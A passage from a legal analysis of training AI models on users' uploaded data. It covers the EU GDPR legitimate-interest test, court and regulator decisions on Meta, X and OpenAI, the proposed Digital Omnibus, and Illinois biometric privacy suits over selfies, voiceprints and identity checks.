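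Necessity can also be harder to show for uploads than for scraped data, because a provider knows its users and can ask their permission. In the 2024 case, the Dutch tennis association had sold its members' details to sponsors, and the Court noted that it could have asked the members first. The EDPB refers to this part of the judgment when it discusses data that a company collects directly from people, but it does not conclude that a company must ask whenever it can.

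The last step, the balancing test, weighs the company's interest against the effect on people. Regulators should consider how private the data are, how much the company uses, whether children are involved, and how likely any harm is. Benefits to users count in the company's favour. Location and financial data can weigh heavily against the company, even though the GDPR does not list them as special categories.

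People's reasonable expectations play a large part in the balance. The EDPB looks at the relationship between the person and the company, the nature of the service, its privacy settings, and whether the person made the data public. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users can reasonably expect it, which is a sensible rule because many chatbot users do not know about training. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of its users across other websites and apps, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the tracking was so extensive and unexpected, particularly if the user was a child.

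If the balance seems to go against the company, it can try to restore it with mitigating measures. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include:

- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can object;
- offering an opt-out from the start that requires no reason;
- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones;
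- letting people report output that reproduces their data;
- publishing the company's own balancing test.

The training switch in a chatbot's settings is a measure of this kind, because it lets users opt out without giving a reason, whereas Article 21 alone would let the provider demand one. It should count for less when few users know about it.

The EDPB's opinion sets out what regulators should examine in each case. It does not declare training lawful or unlawful, and regulators can still disagree about the result. If they find that a company trained a model unlawfully, they can fine it, order it to erase part of a dataset or, in a serious case, order it to delete the model.

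### A selfie, a voice memo and a chat about an illness

Suppose a woman uploads a selfie to a general chatbot to ask about a haircut, records a voice memo for it to transcribe, and types a question about her thyroid test results. The provider wants to train on all three and has turned the training setting on by default.

Before applying the test, the provider has to check for special category data, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and the person having manifestly made the data public, but not legitimate interest. A provider that trains on special category data therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal ground.

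A selfie is usually not biometric data. Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, photographs count as biometric data only when a company processes them by specific technical means that allow it to uniquely identify or authenticate a person. Without this limit, anyone who stored holiday photos for other people would need an exception. A company that trains an image model to draw hair better is not trying to recognise the person in a selfie, so it can normally treat the picture as ordinary personal data. If it used the same picture to build a face recognition system, it would need that person's explicit consent.

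A photo can reveal other sensitive facts, such as a disability or a religion. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that reveal such facts only indirectly can also fall under Article 9. Read literally, that would cover many selfies. The EDPB has taken a narrower view of security camera footage: a recording of someone in a wheelchair does not count as health data unless the operator uses it to deduce something about the person's health.

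Because the selfie falls outside Article 9, the provider has an arguable case under the three-part test. The case would be stronger if the provider had told the woman about training when she uploaded the selfie, blurred her face, and kept the picture out of training long enough for her to object. If the provider could train the software on hair just as well with licensed portraits of paid models, its case would be weaker.

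The provider would find it harder to justify training on the voice memo. A voice, like a face, is biometric data only if the company processes it to identify the speaker, so training a transcription system does not normally require explicit consent. But Google's opt-in for Gemini audio makes it difficult for a competitor to show that it needs recordings from people who were never asked. The purpose also matters, because someone who wanted a shopping list typed out would hardly expect the recording to be used to mimic their voice. The EDPB cites a model fine-tuned on a person's recordings for that purpose as an example of one that necessarily contains personal data.

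The question about the thyroid test is clearly health data. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy, the Court of Justice held that even customers' online orders for non-prescription medicines were health data. The woman has not made her question public, so the provider would need her explicit consent to train on it. A setting that is on by default does not give the provider that consent, however prominent it is.

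In practice, the provider receives her health question among millions of mixed conversations, and filters will miss some of the sensitive ones. Under the Court's 2023 judgment on Meta, as the EDPB quotes it, the prohibition covers a whole set of data if the company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time, even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, this would make it unlawful to train by default on almost any large collection of chats.

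The GDPR contains no exception for sensitive data that a company did not want to receive. Providers can fairly object that they are not looking for health information, and that a rule triggered by one stray sentence would stop nearly all training on real language. But they can also do more to separate such data. When OpenAI launched a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. That commitment does not cover health questions asked in ordinary chats.

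### The Cologne ruling

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered many of these points in May 2025, when the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram data. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta planned to start.

The court found that training AI was a legitimate purpose. It accepted that Meta needed very large amounts of data, which no one could anonymise reliably and completely, and it saw no less intrusive method that would be equally effective. It therefore applied the version of the necessity test that is easier for companies to pass.

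The balance came out in Meta's favour mainly for these reasons:

- Meta would use only data that users had made public and that search engines could also find.
- It would remove identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses.
- It had announced its plans in 2024 and notified users through its apps.
- Users could object, or set their posts to private.

The court recognised that the data would include posts about other people, material about minors and sensitive details, but did not think this outweighed Meta's interest. For sensitive details that users had published about themselves, it could rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. That exception does not apply when someone posts about a friend's illness. For such posts, the court drew on case law about search engines and held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data takes effect only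 once the friend asks Meta to remove the information. This solution is practical but bold, because Meta chose to build this dataset, whereas a search engine has to deal with pages that others have published.

The ruling has limited authority because the judges made only the summary assessment that urgent proceedings allow, and no other European court has to follow it. In August 2025 another German appeal court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because it was not urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

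The ruling also gives companies only limited support for training on private uploads. The court relied heavily on the fact that anyone could already read the posts, which is not true of a diary or a selfie that someone gives to a chatbot. Meta also said it would train on people's questions to its own chatbot, and search engines could not find those questions. A chatbot provider has one advantage over Meta, because its users know they are dealing with an AI company. They may not expect training, but it should surprise them less than it would surprise someone who posted wedding photos in 2009.

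### noyb's objections and the replies

Although noyb did not bring the Cologne case, it had set out its objections in its letter to Meta earlier that month. Its most practical point was that Meta could ask users for consent. noyb argued that even if only a tenth agreed, Meta would have enough data to learn European languages. Meta's defenders can reply that volunteers would be a skewed sample, and the Cologne court wanted an equally effective alternative. Testing whether a tenth would be enough requires experiments, which nobody can run in a few days of urgent proceedings. Since only Meta has the means to run them, it seems reasonable to expect Meta to produce the results.

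noyb also relied on the 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice refused to let Meta's interest in personalised advertising override its users' rights. If Meta needs consent to show someone an advert for shoes, noyb reasoned, it can hardly need less to feed twenty years of that person's posts into a model. The comparison is attractive but imperfect. Personalised advertising depends on building a profile of each user, whereas training mostly extracts general patterns and has no use for a profile. On the other hand, people can stop seeing personalised adverts tomorrow, and they cannot easily take their posts out of a finished model.

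Old posts are the hardest part of Meta's case to defend. The Cologne court's finding about users' expectations covered only posts from late June 2024 onwards, but its decision let Meta use older posts too. The main defence is that users could still object in 2025. That is reasonable for people who opened the app and saw the notice, but those who had stopped using Facebook years earlier without deleting their account were much less likely to hear about it.

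### What regulators have done

Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission usually leads investigations into them for the whole EU. It has mostly negotiated with them over AI training instead of prohibiting it.

Meta first planned to train on European users' posts in the summer of 2024. noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and Meta paused at the Irish regulator's request. The regulator then asked the EDPB for the opinion that contains the three-part test. Meta's revised plan in 2025 offered clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period and more filtering of the data. The Irish regulator let the plan go ahead and required Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards were working. The data protection commissioner in Hamburg considered urgent action of his own but dropped it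 after the Cologne ruling.

The Irish regulator was tougher on X, which had begun training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts in May 2024 and offered an opt-out only later. In August the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. X agreed to stop, and in September it promised never to train Grok on the posts it had collected for that purpose between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator then ended the court case, so no judge ruled on whether X had a legitimate interest. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the training.

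Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. It also faulted OpenAI for its notices to users, its lack of age checks and its failure to report a data breach. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment removed the most prominent European penalty for training a chatbot, but it does not establish that training on users' chats is lawful.

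The Garante also fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it lacked a proper legal ground for using people's data. Replika's users often tell it about their relationships and mental health. The regulator opened a separate investigation into how the company had trained its model.

### Britain and Brazil

Britain kept the three-part test when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, for which organisations can skip the balancing step. AI training is not on the list. Britain has nevertheless been quicker than the EU to let companies go ahead with AI training. Meta resumed its plans for British users in September 2024, after making it simpler to object, while its European plans were still on hold. The British regulator said that it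 had not approved the training and that Meta had to ensure it was lawful.

Brazil's data protection law also recognises legitimate interest and excludes it for sensitive data. In July 2024 the Brazilian regulator ordered Meta to stop training on users' posts, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais if it disobeyed. The regulator objected to Meta's choice of legal ground, its poor notices, the obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data. At the end of August the regulator lifted the ban, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and leave out the accounts of under-18s. The resulting arrangement was much the same as Ireland's.

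### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to address AI training explicitly. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws. Parliament approved the package's changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and they have been in force since July. The GDPR changes are still only a proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on them on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

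| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a ground for training | Possible, but contested | Stated in a new article | Stated in a new article, 88bis |
| Right to object | Article 21, with reasons | Unconditional | Article 21, whatever the legal ground |
| Stray sensitive data in training sets | No specific exception | New exception, with safeguards | New exception for incidental data |
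| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |

The Council's text would let companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many providers already do this, so the change would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour. He expects the balancing test to remain, because the new article refers to the existing legitimate-interest ground, which includes that test.

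noyb reads the same text very differently. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest in AI overrides people's rights, even for data they entered decades ago. It adds that the promised safeguards merely repeat duties that companies already have.

Cornelißen's reading better fits the reference to the existing ground, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis. But noyb's worry has some basis, because once the law names AI training as something that can rest on legitimate interest, judges may look less closely at whether a particular company needed the data. noyb is also right about the right to object. Under Article 21 a company can ask for reasons, while the Commission had proposed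 a right that required none. Old data would still raise the separate question of purpose limitation, unless courts decided that the new article had answered that too.

For the woman with the thyroid question, the rule on sensitive data matters more. According to Cornelißen, a training set could contain such data only as an incidental residue, and companies could not collect them on purpose. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. Her protection therefore depends on what counts as incidental. A provider that trains on millions of private chats does not set out to collect health data, but it knows the chats contain them. If that counts as incidental, she loses the protection of explicit consent where she is most likely to need it.

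White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which the EDPB had also opposed. But the Council added a rule that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. A firm that bought chats with the names replaced might therefore fall outside the GDPR, while contractors who review chats on a provider's behalf would still be covered. The rule should make little difference to selfies, since anyone who knows the person in one can identify them.

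Governments disagree about the AI provisions for different reasons. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law that had avoided doing so. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the rules. Germany pressed hardest for looser rules, including an exemption from the GDPR for some businesses. noyb says that the Council's text passed with German support, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany's known complaints included trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it was not voting to protect users from AI training.

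Parliament is further from agreement. Its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, are working through more than 1,500 amendments. Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Salla, a conservative who used to work for Meta, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. On 19 November 2026 a broad coalition of organisations urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Parliament must settle its position before it can start negotiating with the Council, and it plans to do so in February 2027. In the meantime, a provider that trains on Europeans' uploads without consent must still pass the existing three-part test.

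## Biometric identifiers: when an uploaded face or voice needs a written release

In Illinois, a company needs a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face. A person who never gave one can sue for $1,000 or more, even without having lost anything. In Europe, a provider can defend training on uploads by showing that its interest outweighs the user's, but Illinois allows no such defence for faces and voices. For generative services, the hard question is whether editing a selfie or copying a voice counts as collecting a biometric identifier.

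### What the Illinois statute requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) defines biometric identifiers as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and writing samples, so neither a selfie nor a handwritten diary is an identifier in itself. The act also covers biometric information, meaning any information based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual". Lawmakers passed the act mainly because people can replace a compromised social security number but not a compromised fingerprint or face.

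Section 15 sets out what a company must do:

- It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once they have served their original purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
- It must give the written notice, including the purpose and the period, and receive the written release before it collects anything.
- It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
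- It may disclose the data only if the person consents, if this completes a financial transaction the person asked for, or if the law or a warrant requires it.
- It must protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry.

The ban on selling biometric data applies even if the person signs a release agreeing to the sale. That could matter for old photo collections. Photobucket, a photo storage site, changed its privacy policy so that it could sell the pictures in dormant accounts, and the face and iris data in them, as training data for generative AI. Users sued under the laws of several states, according to Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data*.

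Anyone whose rights under the Illinois statute are violated can sue the company responsible. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is higher, plus lawyers' fees. In 2019, in a case about a boy whose thumbprint the Six Flags amusement park took for a season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people need not show any injury beyond the violation itself.

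Two of the act's exemptions may be broader than they first appear. One covers information that a company captures from a patient in a health care setting. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, revived a suit over an eyewear company's virtual try-on tool because it needed more evidence on whether this exemption applied, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. The other covers certain financial institutions and their affiliates, and Meta invokes it in the case over Emu and NameTag by citing its financial subsidiary. The argument has some support, since federal judges have dismissed BIPA suits against universities because they handle student loans. If it works for Meta, other technology companies with payments subsidiaries, including Google, could try it too.

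### What a violation costs since 2024

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle had violated the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act every time an employee scanned her finger to see her payslips, not only the first time. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

The Illinois General Assembly responded in August 2024 with *Public Act 103-0769*. A person can now recover damages only once if a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method, or repeatedly discloses it to the same recipient.

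The amendment did not mention lawsuits already under way, and several trial courts applied it only to new ones. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit decided three of these cases together in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* and held that the limit covers pending cases too, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. The court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not companies' duties, according to Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The ruling determined whether one plaintiff could seek $5,000 for a single claim or $7.5 million for 1,500 claims, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

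Illinois state courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, and several had earlier ruled the opposite way. Even so, experts expect the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

A user who edits one selfie forty times can therefore recover only once for the collection. But the limit mentions only collection and disclosure, so a lawyer could still argue that profiting from the data, or failing to publish a retention policy, is a separate violation. The limit also may not combine claims from a user who gives the same chatbot both her face and her voice, because those are two different identifiers.

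The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for a written release. A company can collect one with a tick-box, as long as it gives the written notice first.

### Two men who wanted headshots

In late 2025 John Adams, an Illinois resident, uploaded a close-up of his face to Gemini and asked for a professional profile picture for sites like LinkedIn. According to Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, his complaint quotes prompts asking for a suit and tidier hair, and later for more realistic hair and lighter skin under his eyes. Gemini made numerous pictures. Adams then sued Google, alleging that it had scanned his face without his written consent and had not explained how it would store, use and destroy the scans. He hopes to represent other Illinois users, potentially thousands of them.

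Adams filed in a state court in Chicago. By 28 May 2026 the case was before Judge Sunil Harjani in the federal court there, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026).

Cesar Padilla brought a similar case in October 2026 against SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the company behind Grok. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that he uploaded selfies and asked for various images, including a professional headshot, and alleges that Grok "captured biometrics" from the selfies. He filed in federal court in Illinois, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*.

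Both men chose to upload their faces and asked for the edits. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To edit a face as the user asks, the software has to locate its features.
2. Locating them is a scan of face geometry.
3. The company never received a written release for that scan.
4. Therefore the company violated section 15.

Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on this argument yet. Knowing Machines rates its confidence in its answer on BIPA and generative AI as "unsure".

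### Does the software have to locate the face?

In an everyday sense it does, because Gemini could not have lightened the skin under Adams's eyes without somehow locating them. But image models can locate eyes in two very different ways.

A general-purpose image editor divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It processes these numbers together with the prompt, so that the word "hair" mostly affects the patches that contain hair. The software would use the same procedure to recolour a sofa, and it does not have to record where the eyes are or how far the nose is from the chin.

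Other systems add a component made for faces. A detector finds a few fixed points, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software rotates and crops the picture until those points line up, and a recognition network turns the result into a few hundred numbers specific to that face. Pang and colleagues built a system of this kind. The claim that the software locates facial features is literally true of such systems.

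Google describes Gemini as natively multimodal, meaning that it trained the model on text and pictures together. That suggests the general-purpose design but does not rule out separate face software, such as a filter that checks for children or celebrities. The claim that editing *requires* locating features in any measurable sense is therefore too strong, and Adams and Padilla need the narrower claim that these two products did so. A specific allegation may survive a motion to dismiss, but they would later need evidence from the companies' engineers.

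### Would that be a scan of face geometry?

Courts have mostly rejected companies' argument that software which works from a photograph can never violate BIPA because the act excludes photographs. In *Rivera v. Google*, a federal judge refused in 2017 to dismiss two people's claims over face templates that Google allegedly made from pictures taken on Android phones, according to the opinion on Justia. A judge in the litigation against Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from scraped photos, likewise distinguished the photograph from the facial geometry a company extracts from it, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*.

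The exclusion still limits Adams and Padilla's argument, because biometric information, the act's second category, does not include information derived from excluded items such as photographs. They have to show that the numbers were themselves a scan of face geometry, which would make them a biometric identifier.

The wording gives the plaintiffs a decent argument that a scan can count as a biometric identifier even if it cannot identify anyone. The words "used to identify an individual" appear in the definition of biometric information but not in the list of identifiers. Companies can reply that something which cannot identify anyone is hardly an identifier, and that without this limit a filter that puts rabbit ears on a selfie would need a signed release.

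Two courts sided with the companies in June 2024. Mark Martell had uploaded a picture to X, which used software called PhotoDNA to turn images into short codes, or hashes, and check them for nudity and related content. Judge Harjani, who is now hearing the Adams case, dismissed the suit because Martell had not alleged that the hashes identified the people in the pictures, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*. Google can cite this ruling, but PhotoDNA is quite different from the technology in the Adams case. PhotoDNA recognises copies of a picture, so two different photos of Adams would produce unrelated hashes, and it would work equally well on photos without people.

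*Zellmer v. Meta* helps Google more, because Facebook did use face-recognition software. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook turned every face in an upload into a "face signature", compared it with the stored templates of users who had face recognition switched on, and then discarded the signature. The Ninth Circuit accepted evidence that a signature could not identify a non-user like Zellmer, and held that BIPA does not cover data that cannot identify a person. An Illinois judge doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but may well find its reasoning persuasive.

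Engineers have a fairly exact way to say whether a set of numbers can identify a face. A recognition system treats two templates, *a* and *b*, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

If *s* is above a chosen threshold, the system treats both templates as the same person's. This works because the developer trained the network to produce similar numbers for different pictures of one person and dissimilar numbers for pictures of different people. An expert could run the same test on whatever Gemini computes, using two selfies of Adams and a few thousand selfies of strangers. Face templates made from Adams's two selfies would nearly always match. The numbers from a general-purpose editor would probably do much worse, because they also describe his shirt and the wall behind him.

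However, those numbers contain enough detail for the model to draw Adams convincingly, and an engineer could probably train a small extra program to recognise him from them. Whether the numbers "can" identify him then depends on how much extra work a court allows. If it allowed any amount, an ordinary photograph would qualify too, and the act excludes photographs. It seems more sensible to ask whether the company's own system, as built, produces something that can match one face with another.

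The user's account might also count. A federal judge first dismissed claims about passport photos at CVS pharmacies because the customers had not alleged that CVS could connect the face scans with their identities. The judge let the case continue after the customers added that they had given CVS their names and contact details. Adams could make the same argument if he was signed in to a Google account. I find this less convincing as a reading of "identifier", because the account identifies him whether or not anyone scans his face.

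In June 2026, a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go ahead, according to Bilyk's (2026) *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*. In August, the Seventh Circuit upheld Samsung's win against phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, Law360 reports in *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Google and SpaceXAI would struggle to use Samsung's defence because their chatbots normally process uploads on company servers.

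### Is an upload as good as a release?

Adams and Padilla have a stronger argument about the missing release. A release has to follow the written notice, and a prompt about hair cannot replace either. When Adams uploaded a selfie and described the edit, he showed only that he wanted the picture.

Adams probably understood and authorised the edit, but if his complaint is right, nobody followed the rules for obtaining his consent. This is the reverse of the usual problem with online consent, where people complete the formalities without understanding what they are agreeing to. For the edit alone, his claim is largely a technicality. It is more substantial if the company kept a face template afterwards, because the required notice would have told him so.

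Compliance would also cost little, as Ageless's notice before uploads suggests. A company can avoid a public ruling for even less by enforcing an arbitration clause, as Prisma Labs did against Lensa's users.

### When the selfie proves who someone is

The argument over identification mostly disappears when a company asks for a selfie to check a person's identity. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed this for some Claude users since 8 July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the company may ask for a government identity document and a selfie photo or video, and that the policy lists facial geometry templates among the data the company collects.

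José Enrique Ortiz Colon sued Anthropic in November. He says the company made him upload his driving licence to recover his account, then photographed him with his device's camera. According to Sostav.ru's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* (2026), he alleges that Anthropic did not tell him beforehand how long it would keep the data or when it would destroy them, and that the July policy gives no specific period either. He wants to represent other Illinois residents who went through the check.

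An identity check of this kind normally compares the face on the licence with the face in front of the camera, so the software must produce numbers that can match the two. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that such numbers cannot identify anyone. The dispute is more likely to be about what Anthropic told him. BIPA requires the company to state the "length of term" in writing before it collects the data, and a general promise to keep data only as long as necessary may not satisfy that. The act also requires the company to destroy the data once it has served its purpose. For an identity check, that is soon after the person passes or fails, unless the company can give a continuing reason for keeping the template.

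Ortiz Colon had to show his face or lose his account, so he also had less choice than Adams, who could have gone to a photographer.

### When a recording becomes a voiceprint

BIPA's list of biometric identifiers includes voiceprints but not voice recordings, so a company that stores a voice memo collects a biometric identifier only if its software extracts a voiceprint from the memo.

Transcription software is designed to recover the words, and it works better the less it is affected by differences between voices. Speaker recognition relies on those differences. It cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the strength of the different frequencies in each, and condenses the results into one list of numbers that stays much the same whatever the person says. That list is a voiceprint in the technical sense, and software can compare two of them with the same formula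 it uses for faces. Some services fall in between, such as meeting recorders that label speakers without necessarily knowing their names.

Voice cloning is closer to speaker recognition than to transcription, because the software must keep whatever makes the speaker sound like herself. Many cloning systems use a speaker-recognition network to do this. A company that offers cloning therefore has good reason to get a release, and the 2024 amendment to BIPA makes that easy. It defines an electronic signature to include an "electronic sound", so a user could sign by speaking. Google's Instant Custom Voice already requires the speaker to record a consent statement, though BIPA would still require written notice of why the data is collected and how long it will be kept.

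In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman alleges that Meta collected voiceprints from Messenger users, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). When the judge let the case continue in June 2026, the parties still disputed whether her recordings could identify her, so the ruling does not establish that Meta made a voiceprint of her. But it suggests that a company cannot end such a case just by saying it collected only recordings, if there is real evidence about what its systems could do with them.

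Cases are simple only when a company uses voices to check identities. Whole Foods paid $300,000 in early 2023 to settle with 330 warehouse workers who said it had used their voiceprints to verify who they were. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) describes this as the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints.

Meisel's article mainly covers nine class actions that Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed in May 2026 against Adobe, Alphabet and Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. The plaintiffs allege that the companies trained voice models on recordings of them from broadcasts, podcasts and audiobooks without asking. The plaintiffs never gave these recordings to a chatbot, so the cases resemble disputes over scraping more than they resemble Adams's case. The suit against Google refers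 to thousands of hours of speech, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. It also relies on Illinois laws about publicity rights and consumer fraud, according to Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026).

These cases could still matter a great deal to people who upload their own voices, because a court may have to decide whether training a voice model extracts voiceprints. Loevy's *Dorcus v Adobe Complaint* (2026) argues that it does, noting that Adobe's tools can tell speakers apart and can translate a recording while keeping the speaker's tone and rhythm. This is good evidence that the finished tools process individual voices, but weaker evidence about training, since a model can learn from thousands of narrators how voices vary without keeping a usable voiceprint of any of them. By late May the court had assigned judges to at least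 some of the nine cases, but they have yet to rule on this point.

### Texas, Washington and Colorado

Illinois is the only one of these four states where a person can collect a fixed sum for a missing release.

| State | When the law covers an uploaded face or voice | Permission | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The software makes a scan of face geometry or a voiceprint | Written notice and written release | The person, for $1,000 or $5,000 |
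| Texas | A company captures face geometry or a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, with a broad exemption for AI since 2026 | Notice and consent, not necessarily in writing | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington | A 2017 law excludes data generated from photos and recordings. A 2023 law on health data covers images and recordings from which someone could extract a template | Under the 2023 law, consent, unless the user's request makes the collection necessary | The attorney general. Under the 2023 law also the person, who must prove a loss |
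| Colorado | A company generates data that it could use to identify someone uniquely | Notice and consent | The attorney general and district attorneys |

Since 1 January 2026, the Texas law has not applied to biometric identifiers that companies use to develop, train or offer AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. This is in effect the limit that Google wants Illinois judges to read into their state's law. If Adams lived in Dallas, the exemption would probably defeat his claim even if Gemini had measured his face, and he could not have sued under the Texas law anyway. If a company captures an identifier for training and later uses it for another commercial purpose, the duty to destroy it and the penalties apply again. Another exemption, for preventing fraud and security incidents, might cover even an identity check like Anthropic's.

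Washington's 2023 law comes closest to treating the edit and the training separately. A company may collect the data it needs to provide what the user asked for, so it would not need separate consent to tidy Adams's hair. Training a future model isn't necessary for that edit, so it would need his consent if the picture counts as biometric data. Colorado's law, in force since July 2025, requires a company to delete a biometric identifier within 24 months of the person's last contact with the company, while Illinois's BIPA allows three years.

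### Who gains from large damages?

Critics of BIPA say that it mostly rewards lawyers. Cities 92.9 reports that no BIPA suit has established real harm to the people who sued, that companies settle to avoid the risk of a jury trial, and that lawyers have collected hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. The sums involved can be strange. The figure in the headline of Techlicious' *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit* equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, over an app that sorts their photos. People in Clearview's database settled for a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million, because it could not have paid what it might have owed, according to ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026). The settlement therefore gives them a financial interest in Clearview's growth.

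Defenders reply that nobody can undo the loss of a face or a voice, so the law has to act before any harm appears. They can also cite evidence of deterrence. Meisel reports that plaintiffs began to grow scarce as companies adopted policies to comply with BIPA. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million over its photo-tagging feature, and a year later it announced that it would shut down the face recognition behind the feature and delete more than a billion templates. The settlement probably contributed to that decision, though it was surely not the only reason.

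In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement. Users who claimed got roughly $400 each, and as a group they received most of the money. By contrast, according to Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), Google paid Texas $1.375 billion in 2025 over claims that included voiceprints and facial geometry, and that money went to the state rather than to the people whose faces and voices were at issue.

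The 2024 amendment addresses the strongest complaint, that an employee could claim for every finger scan in a career. It does less to protect a company whose chatbot has millions of users. Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers* notes that plaintiffs now rely on the size of the class and allegations of reckless conduct. If 100,000 people in Illinois had edited selfies with Gemini, the lower sum of $1,000 each would total $100 million. Arbitration clauses do not always protect a company either, because lawyers can file thousands of individual claims at once and leave the company owing millions of dollars in fees, as National Law Review explains.

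Fixed damages make sense when a company has spent years storing a template that could identify someone, because that person can seldom prove a loss and would otherwise have no reason to sue. They are much harder to justify when an editing tool deletes the face data once the picture is finished. BIPA sets the same $1,000 for both, so how well it protects people who upload selfies will depend heavily on whether judges limit it to data that can identify them.

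## Digital likeness: consent to being imitated

A company can hold a valid release for scanning someone's face and still have no permission to put that face in an advert. Biometric law governs what a company extracts from a face or voice. A separate permission covers a digital likeness, which is a generated image, video or voice presented as a particular real person.

A singer could let a company use an hour of her speech to improve its transcription software, but refuse to let anyone generate new speech in her voice. She could also let a radio drama imitate her using a voice model built from an impressionist's recordings, without sharing any of her own.

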